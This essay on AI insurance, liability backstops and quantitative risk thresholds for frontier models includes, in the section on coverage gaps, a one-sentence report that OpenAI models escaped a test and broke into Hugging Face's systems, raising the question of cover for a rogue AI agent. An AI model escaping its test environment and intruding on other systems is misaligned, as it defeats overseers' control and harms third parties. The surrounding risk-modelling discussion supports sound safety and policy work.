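The mixed portfolio looks slightly safer than the independent one under the one-in-200 standard, because a disaster expected once in 1,000 years is too rare to affect the required capital. An insurer that holds only the required $18 million can charge $13,800, which is $100 less than it would charge for independent losses. If the shared fault then occurs, the insurer can pay less than 2 cents of each dollar claimed.

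The average loss over the worst 0.5 percent of years reveals the danger. A billion-dollar loss occurs in a fifth of those years, and the rest cost about $19 million each, so the average is 0.2 × $1 billion + 0.8 × $19 million, or about $215 million. Swiss solvency rules use an average of this kind, over the worst 1 percent of years. An insurer holding $215 million would still be well short of $1 billion. An insurer holding the full $1 billion would have to charge about $112,000 and would lose its clients to a competitor charging $13,800.

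Insurers normally limit how much they can lose from a single event by spreading their business across places and industries, and by buying cover from reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. Both methods work poorly if hospitals, banks and law firms in every country rely on the same few models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Ordinary software can also fail this way, as it did in 2024 when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

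### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang wrote *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025) for the Geneva Association, an international think tank of insurance chief executives. It applies Berliner's criteria to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code.

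| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Does generative AI fail outright? |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses that occur by chance and with some regularity | No |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that the insurer can pay for | Yes |
| Average loss amount | A moderate cost per incident | Yes |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate how often they occur | No |
| Information asymmetry | Clients who don't know much more about the risk than the insurer does | Yes |
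| Adequate premiums | A price that covers the costs and that clients can afford | No |
| Acceptable coverage limits | A maximum payout high enough to be useful to clients | No |
| Consistency with public policy | Cover that doesn't conflict with society's values | No |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that the law allows, under reasonably settled rules | No |

CSIS's paper is inconsistent about these results. Its list of key judgments gives loss frequency, rather than average loss amount, as a failed criterion, but its detailed discussion agrees with the original report. The difference affects what needs to be fixed, because Jia and colleagues consider frequency a problem of scarce data and expect enough incidents in the medium term, but more data would not reduce the size of large losses.

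Most of the other criteria are also hard to meet. The Geneva Association report calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion. It covers only risks to businesses, not wider harms to society, so its assessment of the maximum possible loss would presumably be worse if it included catastrophes.

Past losses vary so much in size and cause that an underwriter who pooled them would get an average that described none of them. CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's error cost Air Canada with the $25 million that the engineering company Arup lost to a deepfake and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The largest is more than a million times the smallest. CSIS treats all three as cases of a system that confidently generates false content, but Arup was the victim of fraud and Anthropic's settlement concerned pirated books.

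Information asymmetry causes two further problems. One is moral hazard, in which a client takes less care because the insurer will pay for losses. The other is adverse selection, in which the riskiest clients are the most eager to buy. Suppose that half of the 1,000 companies test their AI carefully and have a 0.5 percent chance of a $1 million loss, while the rest have a 1.5 percent chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge all of them for an average expected loss of $10,000. The careful companies expect to lose only $5,000 and may go without cover. If they do, the insurer is left with clients who expect to lose $15,000 each, and it has to raise its price.

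A Geneva Association survey of 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance found some signs of this. Companies that had suffered severe AI failures, or that used generative AI more often, wanted cover more. More than 90 percent of respondents said they needed insurance for AI risks. About half would pay 10 to 20 percent more for it, and over 15 percent would pay more than that (Carrier Management, 2025). The Geneva Association report calls the stated willingness to pay surprisingly high and advises caution, since survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state.

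### Exclusions and specialist cover in 2026

Many companies have had AI cover without asking for it, because their older policies didn't exclude AI. Lawyers and insurers call this "silent AI". According to CSIS, a July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurer in San Francisco, estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in unpriced silent cover. An insurer with such cover may have a large accumulation of AI risk without knowing it.

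Insurers have responded by excluding some AI losses from coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy against injury and damage claims. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes it as excluding bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury that arise from generative AI. More than 60 insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions by the time of the CSIS paper. The paper also cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests.

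Some AI exclusions are broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the injury. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, points out that AI already drafts marketing materials and screens job applicants, so an exclusion like this could affect ordinary lawsuits. Some policies that cover directors against lawsuits now exclude every claim arising from the use, development or deployment of AI.

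An AI incident can also span several policies and still go uncovered. If a hiring tool leaks applicants' records and rejects older candidates, one policy may cover the leak and another the discrimination, each with its own AI exclusion. Coverage may also depend on how a policy defines "user". After OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, a group of security experts advised companies to check that definition. If a "user" has to be an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

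Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warned insurance brokers that AI exclusions were spreading and that most of their clients hadn't checked their cover. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reported a similar warning from Erin Kenneally that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Kenneally's company aims to sell underwriters the evidence to price AI risks, so it benefits from the concern, but the number of filings supports the warning.

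An AI exclusion is weak evidence that AI is too dangerous. It may only mean that the insurer can't estimate the risk or wants the option to refuse cover later. AIG, for example, filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. In May 2026, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that worries about insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They pointed out that existing policies were already paying some AI claims, and they expected a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one had for cyberattacks. However, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and AI developers will release many generations of models over a similar period.

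Specialist insurers have already begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re agrees with a client on an error rate for a particular AI system and pays if the system does worse. This avoids many arguments about fault, but it requires the kind of measurable limit that most AI developers' safety frameworks lack. Armilla covers losses from hallucinations and poor performance up to $25 million per client. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover to companies whose AI agents meet its safety standard, and outside testers check the agents every quarter.

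These products work best when the underwriter can inspect the system. The insurer AXA XL, for example, added generative AI to its cyber policies only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. A small business that relies on someone else's model may therefore struggle to find cover, even though it cannot inspect the model or fix its faults.

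### The cover that frontier developers can buy

Frontier developers need much higher limits, and the insurance market hasn't provided them. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Property damage of just over $1 billion, enough to meet California's definition of a catastrophe, would be more than three times that cover.

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in October 2026, when it filed to go public. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity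 or expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). These warnings show that the company doesn't expect insurance to pay for the worst outcomes, but they aren't estimates of how likely those outcomes are, because companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in such filings.

Anthropic's copyright settlement was far from catastrophic, but *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance didn't fully pay for it. Sellers also reports that the filing disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without an upper limit.

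OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, insurance companies that a business owns to cover its own risks. A captive makes its owner set money aside in advance. But unless the captive buys reinsurance, the money still comes from the owner, and no independent underwriter has judged the risk.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a model and a fault costs it $10 million, the hospital bears $9.8 million of the loss under those terms. Major developers protect customers against some copyright claims, but CSIS notes that this protection doesn't cover injuries, deaths or discrimination.

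### Government backstops for nuclear accidents and terrorism

Governments have stepped in before when private insurers wouldn't cover very large correlated losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made it possible to insure commercial nuclear power in the United States, and Congress has since extended it to 2065. Each operator carries a first layer of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that layer covers, all the operators then pay into a second layer, so each has a financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors. The law caps the industry's total liability, and Congress decides how to handle any losses above the cap.

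Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, when reinsurers were withdrawing from terrorism cover after Irish Republican Army bombings in London. Insurers pay premiums into the pool, and the Treasury provides money if the pool runs out. Since 2018 the pool has also covered physical damage from cyberterrorism. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. Once the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism, an insurer pays its share of the losses and the federal government covers most of the rest, up to an overall limit.

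A government backstop, such as an agreement to pay all losses above $50 million in a year, can make insurance far cheaper. Without one, an insurer with the mixed portfolio had to charge about $112,000 per client to survive the shared fault.

- Insurer's expected loss: about $9,050 per client.
- Running costs: $3,000.
- Charge for capital: 10% × $41 million ÷ 1,000 clients = $4,100.
- Premium: about $16,150.

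The government would pay $950 million once in 1,000 years, an average of $950 per client per year. It can do this cheaply because it can borrow or raise taxes after a disaster instead of keeping $950 million ready. If it charges nothing for the promise, taxpayers subsidize the clients. The insurer's loss in a shared disaster also falls from $1 billion to $50 million, so the insurer has much less reason to check the model for faults.

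According to CSIS, the AIUC report warned that the American terrorism insurance program works in practice as a subsidy, and it preferred Price-Anderson's layered structure. The report, whose 37 co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, sketches a version for AI that starts with about $500 million of private coverage, followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars, with the government covering losses beyond both. AI developers and insurers would benefit from a government guarantee, so legislators should examine the size of the first two layers carefully. CSIS also favors a layered backstop but wants better data on losses before Congress authorizes one.

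AI would be harder to fit into such a scheme than nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, under one safety regulator, and an accident has an identifiable source. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, many of which might not know which model their software uses. The law would have to specify what counts as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to losses of about $1.4 billion. Victims of an AI catastrophe could wait just as long for compensation if the law defined the term vaguely.

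### What a premium reveals

Insurance prices offer some evidence of how dangerous AI is, because underwriters have money at stake and developers can't simply choose their own premiums. But insurers and their clients usually keep premiums confidential, and even a published premium would reflect only what the insurer may have to pay, which can be far less than the harm. Suppose a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, for which courts would hold the developer fully responsible. The developer has $20 billion in assets and $300 million in insurance. The insurer's expected payout for this disaster is at most $300,000 a year, while the expected harm is $100 million a year.

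| | Size of loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to everyone | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Most the developer could pay from its own assets | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Most the insurer could pay | $300 million | $300,000 |

The insurer's expected loss is $300,000 a year, or 0.3 percent of the expected harm. If the insurer doubled that amount to cover costs and capital, the premium would be $600,000, which would make a very dangerous model look like a modest business risk. The premium would stay the same if the possible disaster grew to $1 trillion, because the insurer would still pay no more than $300 million.

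The law can widen the gap. Victims may be unable to prove which model contributed to an attack, or a court may blame only the criminals who used it. Some harms, such as a loss of public trust, may give nobody a right to sue, and human extinction would leave no one to make a claim.

Underwriters charge more when they are uncertain, so a fairly safe product can also have a high premium. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers couldn't properly evaluate frontier models, partly because developers restrict access to some of them, and that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Premiums can fall when more insurers compete for clients, even if safety hasn't improved. A change in premium is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the policy's limits, its exclusions and the underwriter's estimate of expected loss.

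### Compulsory cover and audits

Governments could narrow the gap by making developers buy more insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has proposed compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modeled on nuclear power. Car insurance is another precedent. Massachusetts required drivers to carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same, so the victim of a careless driver can usually recover something even if the driver is poor.

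If the law required the developer in the example to carry $10 billion of cover, the insurer's expected loss would rise from $300,000 to $10 million a year, which is 10 percent of the expected harm. The insurer would then have a much stronger reason to inspect the model, because an audit that halved the chance of disaster would save it an average of $5 million a year, compared with $150,000 under the smaller policy. The best argument for compulsory cover is that it gives somebody other than the developer a reason to pay for safety checks.

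But a law requiring insurance can't create the capital to pay claims. A $10 billion requirement would be more than 30 times the cover that OpenAI reportedly had. If no insurer offered that much, the requirement would amount to a ban unless developers could use a shared pool or a government backstop. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature should make the choice openly, because the amount of capital in the insurance market is a poor measure of how much risk the public should accept.

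Insurers have a mixed record as safety regulators. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape American building rules. Car insurers pay for crash tests that have influenced vehicle design for decades. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that cyber insurers similarly improved security by asking clients detailed questions about their safeguards. It recommends that insurers require good risk management from AI users as a condition of cover.

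The evidence from cyber insurance is less encouraging. The academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found in 2025 that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance further attacks. The OECD essay itself describes how, before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed complicated mortgage investments that they couldn't properly assess, which made those investments more attractive to buyers. An insurer that approved AI systems it didn't understand could spread risk in a similar way.

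Better audits would give insurers some of the information they lack. Connecticut has authorized its consumer protection department to license up to five independent organizations to verify AI systems, in a voluntary trial that begins in July 2027. CSIS supports this approach in a paper sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea. CSIS also recommends a national database of AI incidents, in which companies could report failures confidentially, as pilots report near misses. The database would help underwriters price common failures, such as a chatbot's false promises to customers, much sooner than it would help them price a disaster that has never happened.

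Legal protection for developers who pass an audit can undo some of the audit's benefit. Under an Ohio bill, courts would presume that the developer of a verified system isn't liable for the kinds of harm the audit covered. Victims could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as concealing a danger. The rule might persuade developers to accept audits, but it would also reduce what their insurers expect to pay, so a verified system could have a lower premium even if it were no safer.

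## Turning a risk tolerance into limits that can be tested

Auditors can check a limit only if it applies to something they can measure. No test of an AI model measures the probability that it will contribute to a disaster, because that probability also depends on who uses the model, what they attempt and whether anyone stops them. A company with a risk tolerance therefore has to convert it into limits on things it can test, such as how well the model performs a dangerous task and how often its safeguards fail.

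### Tolerance, danger and safeguards

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn a risk tolerance into testable limits. The company sets a tolerance, then chooses one indicator of danger, such as the AI model's score on a hacking test, and one indicator of how well its safeguards work, such as the number of times a month that users get around them. A risk model, which estimates each step from what a system can do to the harm that follows, connects both indicators to the tolerance. Once the company has set values for any two of the three, the risk model determines the third.

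The resulting limits come in pairs, one for what the model can do and one for the protection it then needs. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, needs a specified level of protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. A company that can't provide that protection must pause development until it can.

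The tolerance also works as a budget that the company divides among different kinds of harm, which keeps each team from accepting risk up to the total. Campos and colleagues write that, in practice, developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks, so they can mainly vary how capable the model is. They also concede that the numerical link between capabilities and risk is still difficult to establish.

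### A fraud example

Suppose criminals attempt 200 large frauds a year, and each success costs the victims $100 million. Without safeguards, a new AI model would raise the success rate by three percentage points. Its developer will tolerate $60 million a year in added losses.

- Added successes: 200 × 0.03 = 6 per year.
- Added loss: 6 × $100 million = $600 million per year.
- Share of the added harm that safeguards must stop: 1 − 60/600 = 90%.

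The same arithmetic works in any direction.

| What the company fixes | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance of $60 million; success rate up 3 points | Safeguards must stop 90% of the added harm |
| Tolerance of $60 million; safeguards stop 80% | The model may raise the success rate by at most 1.5 points |
| Success rate up 3 points; safeguards stop 80% | The company is accepting $120 million a year in added losses |

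If the number of attempts doubles to 400 for reasons unrelated to AI, the added loss doubles to $1.2 billion and the safeguards must stop 95 percent of it, which halves the share of harm that may get through. A company whose safeguards still stopped only 90 percent would exceed its tolerance by $60 million a year, even though its model had not changed. For this reason, Campos and colleagues want developers to monitor outside conditions too, such as how much criminals use AI.

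The requirement is stricter still if AI causes the extra attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with it, which counts the additional attempts as well as the higher success rate. If 5 percent of 200 attempted frauds succeeded before AI and 8 percent of 400 succeed with it, AI adds 400 × 0.08 − 200 × 0.05 = 22 successful frauds. The added loss is $2.2 billion, and the safeguards must stop about 97 percent of it.

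The limit also depends on whether the tolerance is an average loss or a probability. Safeguards that stop 90 percent of the original harm leave an average of 0.6 added frauds a year. If these occur independently, there is still a 45 percent chance of at least one each year (1 − e⁻⁰·⁶). To keep that chance at or below 5 percent, a company would need safeguards that stop about 99 percent of the harm.

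Refusing 90 percent of harmful requests can prevent less than 90 percent of the harm, because a criminal can try again after a refusal. The harm also depends on how a company releases its model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the estimated harm by a factor for the type of access. This factor can be higher for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards.

### Probabilistic risk assessment and scenarios

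The fraud example assumes a known success rate. Engineers estimate such figures with probabilistic risk assessment, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first applied on a large scale in its Reactor Safety Study of 1975. They divide an accident into smaller events, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. A fault tree works backward from the accident to its possible causes, and an event tree works forward from an initial failure to its possible consequences.

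Reactors have known parts, whereas a general-purpose model can fail or be useful to criminals in ways that nobody has listed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the method that Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues developed for AI. Assessors systematically examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from these to possible harms and place each risk in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability. The search is thorough, but it can produce more scenarios than anyone has time to study.

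Scenario-based estimation starts by selecting a smaller set of scenarios. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define each scenario by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They make these estimates first for a world without AI and then for attackers who have it.

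The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. For example, a fraudster might have to reach the right employee, persuade them to approve a payment, and move the money before the bank stops it.

- Without AI: 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5%.
- With AI: 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.5 = 8%.

Here AI helps with the first two steps but not the third. With this breakdown, the company can test how much its model helps people reach and persuade employees. The breakdown also shows where other defenses would work. If banks halved the criminals' chance of moving the money, the success rate with AI would fall to 4 percent, lower than it was without AI.

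### Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set limits on AI cyber risk, with phishing as a case study. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows. Each fact has a table giving its probability for every combination of the facts that influence it. The network can include defenses as well as attacks, and its estimates change as new evidence arrives.

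For example, a company might think there is a 30 percent chance that its new model can run a convincing fraud from start to finish. The company puts the yearly chance of a major wave of fraud at 10 percent if the model can do this and 2 percent if it can't. The model then passes a test that 90 percent of capable models and 20 percent of incapable ones pass.

- Risk before the test: 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%.
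- Chance that the model is capable, given the pass: 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14) = 66%.
- Risk after the test: 0.66 × 10% + 0.34 × 2% = 7.3%.

If the tolerance is 5 percent, the company was within it before the test and is over it now.

Standard versions of these networks can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other. The tables also grow quickly. A fact that depends on ten yes-or-no facts needs a table with 1,024 rows (2¹⁰), and few experts could fill it in sensibly.

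The two approaches overlap, since Murray and colleagues use a simple Bayesian network to do the calculations for their scenarios. The main difference is that Murray and colleagues follow particular attacks in detail, while Jackson's group maps the wider system that determines whether risk crosses a limit. A company converting its risk tolerance into limits for the first time would probably do better to start with a few scenarios, because outsiders can check a short list of steps more easily than a large network.

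### Collecting and combining expert estimates

Many of the numbers in a risk model have to come from expert judgment, because criminals' failure rates aren't public and most of the feared harms haven't happened. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, in which experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group, and revise them alone before the researchers combine the results. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

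An expert might estimate how likely a criminal group is to complete one step of an attack if the group's AI model can reliably solve a given test exercise but nothing harder. A company can use such estimates to convert a test score into an estimate of risk, and then work backward from its risk tolerance to the score at which it needs stronger safeguards.

Researchers often combine the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. In Murray and colleagues' version, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. After many repetitions, the results show how likely losses of different sizes are.

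What the company has to do can depend on how it summarizes the experts' estimates. Suppose three experts estimate the added loss from fraud at $60 million, $200 million and $1.54 billion a year, and the company's tolerance is $60 million a year.

| Estimate used | Added loss per year | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $60 million | 0% |
| Median | $200 million | 70% |
| Average | $600 million | 90% |
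| Highest | $1.54 billion | 96% |

If a tolerance is defined as an expected loss, the average of the estimates is the right choice, because the median ignores how bad the worst case is. A cautious company would use a figure higher than the average. Either way, the company should choose the rule before it sees the estimates.

Discussion helps experts correct misunderstandings, but it can also lead a group to agree by chance. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. The two discussion groups reached different estimates because each had settled on a different line of reasoning.

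Larger panels don't guarantee accuracy either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if nobody took additional precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that these estimates summarize beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. A developer also couldn't derive a safeguard from the estimates, because they don't relate the harm to what any particular model can do.

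Subject experts may not be the best people to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of a randomized trial of AI assistance in a laboratory. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. This is a reason to include both groups on a panel, though predicting the result of a trial is easier than predicting a catastrophe.

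### Two published estimates of misuse risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to turn a risk tolerance into testable limits. The researchers built nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, a test based on real software flaws, as indicators of danger. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part in two rounds of estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. To broaden the coverage, they also had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts.

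In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated yearly damage was higher with the AI of 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. Estimated damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large overall reduction. The decreases may also be an artifact, since the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data supported, which lowered the averages.

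The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Experts whose guesses were far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but some hardly did. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range was 0.38 on average and varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline figure without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline.

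Human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, but their estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In the fraud example, if the added loss were $6 billion instead of $600 million, the safeguards would have to be 99 percent effective instead of 90 percent. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The study is more useful for showing where experts disagree. Better data on the number of attackers would probably help more than another round of estimates for each step.

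The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, as well as the effect of safeguards. These are the experts' median answers for one scenario.

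| Situation in 2028 | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

By these figures, AI adds 0.95 percentage points and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, or about 89 percent. A company that tolerated an increase of 0.1 points would just meet its limit. But it couldn't meet that limit alone, because the estimate assumes that governments require DNA suppliers to screen their customers.

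The survey also shows why a company must keep testing its models instead of relying on forecasts of when they will become dangerous. Most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

### Whether a tolerance should decide releases

Koessler and colleagues argue that, because risk estimates are so uncertain, a risk tolerance should inform decisions but not yet determine them. A company would use its tolerance and a risk model to find the capabilities at which risk becomes too high, and use that result to help set its capability thresholds. It could still depart from the result, and release a model whose estimated risk exceeded the tolerance, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability had large benefits.

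They see several advantages in even a non-binding tolerance. A company can use it to compare cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units, and so avoid unknowingly accepting far more risk from one than from the other. A level set in advance is also harder to adjust to suit a finished product, as with the criteria that device makers write into their plans. And a tolerance leaves companies free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes particular ones may soon be out of date.

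Their main objection to a binding tolerance is that risk estimates aren't reliable enough, partly because companies understand their models while governments hold intelligence about attackers. To counter the incentive to produce low estimates, they suggest having different assessors estimate each step, so that nobody can easily steer the total risk estimate.

A company that sets capability thresholds without stating a risk tolerance still has to judge how much risk is acceptable. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* illustrates this with a conversation about whether a set of safeguards is adequate. One person worries about a threat that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5 percent and accepts it, because reducing it much further would be hard and inaction seems at least as risky. Their dispute is partly about how much risk to accept, which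 no test of the model can settle. If the company publishes only the threshold, outsiders cannot challenge the reasoning behind it.

Koessler and colleagues agree that companies already choose implicitly how much risk to accept. A company can therefore publish its tolerance, and the estimate behind each threshold, without basing release decisions on the number alone. If it releases a model whose estimated risk exceeds the tolerance, it has to explain why.

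### Signs of a bad conversion

Unstated assumptions are the hardest fault for an outsider to find. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, report that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose two safeguards each stop 90 percent of the added frauds. If they fail independently, 1 percent of the frauds get through, and the $600 million in added losses falls to $6 million. If the frauds that get past one also get past the other, 10 percent get through, and the added losses are $60 million. A good conversion lists each assumption with its evidence, so the company knows which to revisit when a more capable model or a new kind of attack appears.

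A single figure without a range is another warning sign. If AI might raise the fraud success rate by one to nine percentage points, the added loss could range from $200 million to $1.8 billion, and the safeguards would have to stop between 70 and about 97 percent of it. A company that reports only "90 percent" hides this uncertainty. Sometimes there is too little evidence to give any figure. Anterola and colleagues concluded this about biological weapons and identified the missing evidence instead.

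A conversion can also leave out scenarios. Murray and colleagues' categories allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack, many of them implausible, and their cyber study modeled nine. Workshop participants warned that risk totals based on modeled scenarios may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company compare safeguards, but the company can't use it to show that risk is within a tolerance. If the developer in the fraud example overlooked a second type of fraud that would cause another $600 million in losses a year, safeguards that stop 90 percent of both types would leave $120 million in losses, twice the tolerance.

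## Rare harms and the evidence a small number needs

A company can set a tolerance of one in a million and work out what its safeguards must achieve, yet still be unable to show that it has met the limit. If the true chance of failure is one in a million, 1,000 tests will almost certainly find no failures. But they will also find none about 90 percent of the time if the true chance is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the limit.

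### The rule of three

Suppose that every test has the same chance of failure, p, and that the tests are independent. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate so high that the clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The highest rate they can't rule out therefore satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean tests, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that no patient had died in their series of operations. For a surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths, the upper bound on the death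 rate is about 1 in 100.

The rule also gives the evidence that a stated level of risk needs.

- 1 in 1 million per use: 3 million clean uses.
- 1 in 10,000 per year: 30,000 clean system-years, such as 3,000 identical plants that each run for ten years.
- 1 in 1 billion per flight hour: 3 billion clean flight hours.

If a fleet of 1,000 airplanes flew 90 million hours in its working life without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 30 million per hour, which is too high to show that the fleet met the one-in-a-billion limit. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours flown.

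Counting failures is also difficult when the harm has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study planned around the calculation that if none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the upper bound on the painkiller's risk would be 2.4 in 1,000. But about 16 patients were expected to have liver problems anyway, so the study added comparison groups. An AI developer faces the same difficulty in measuring its model's marginal risk of fraud, because people also commit fraud without the model.

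### Software too reliable to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what this means for the computers that fly airplanes. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing.

| Copies on test | Average time until one failure |
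|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Engineers hoped to shorten the wait by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation saves some time but far too little, and nobody could check that the trend continued that far.

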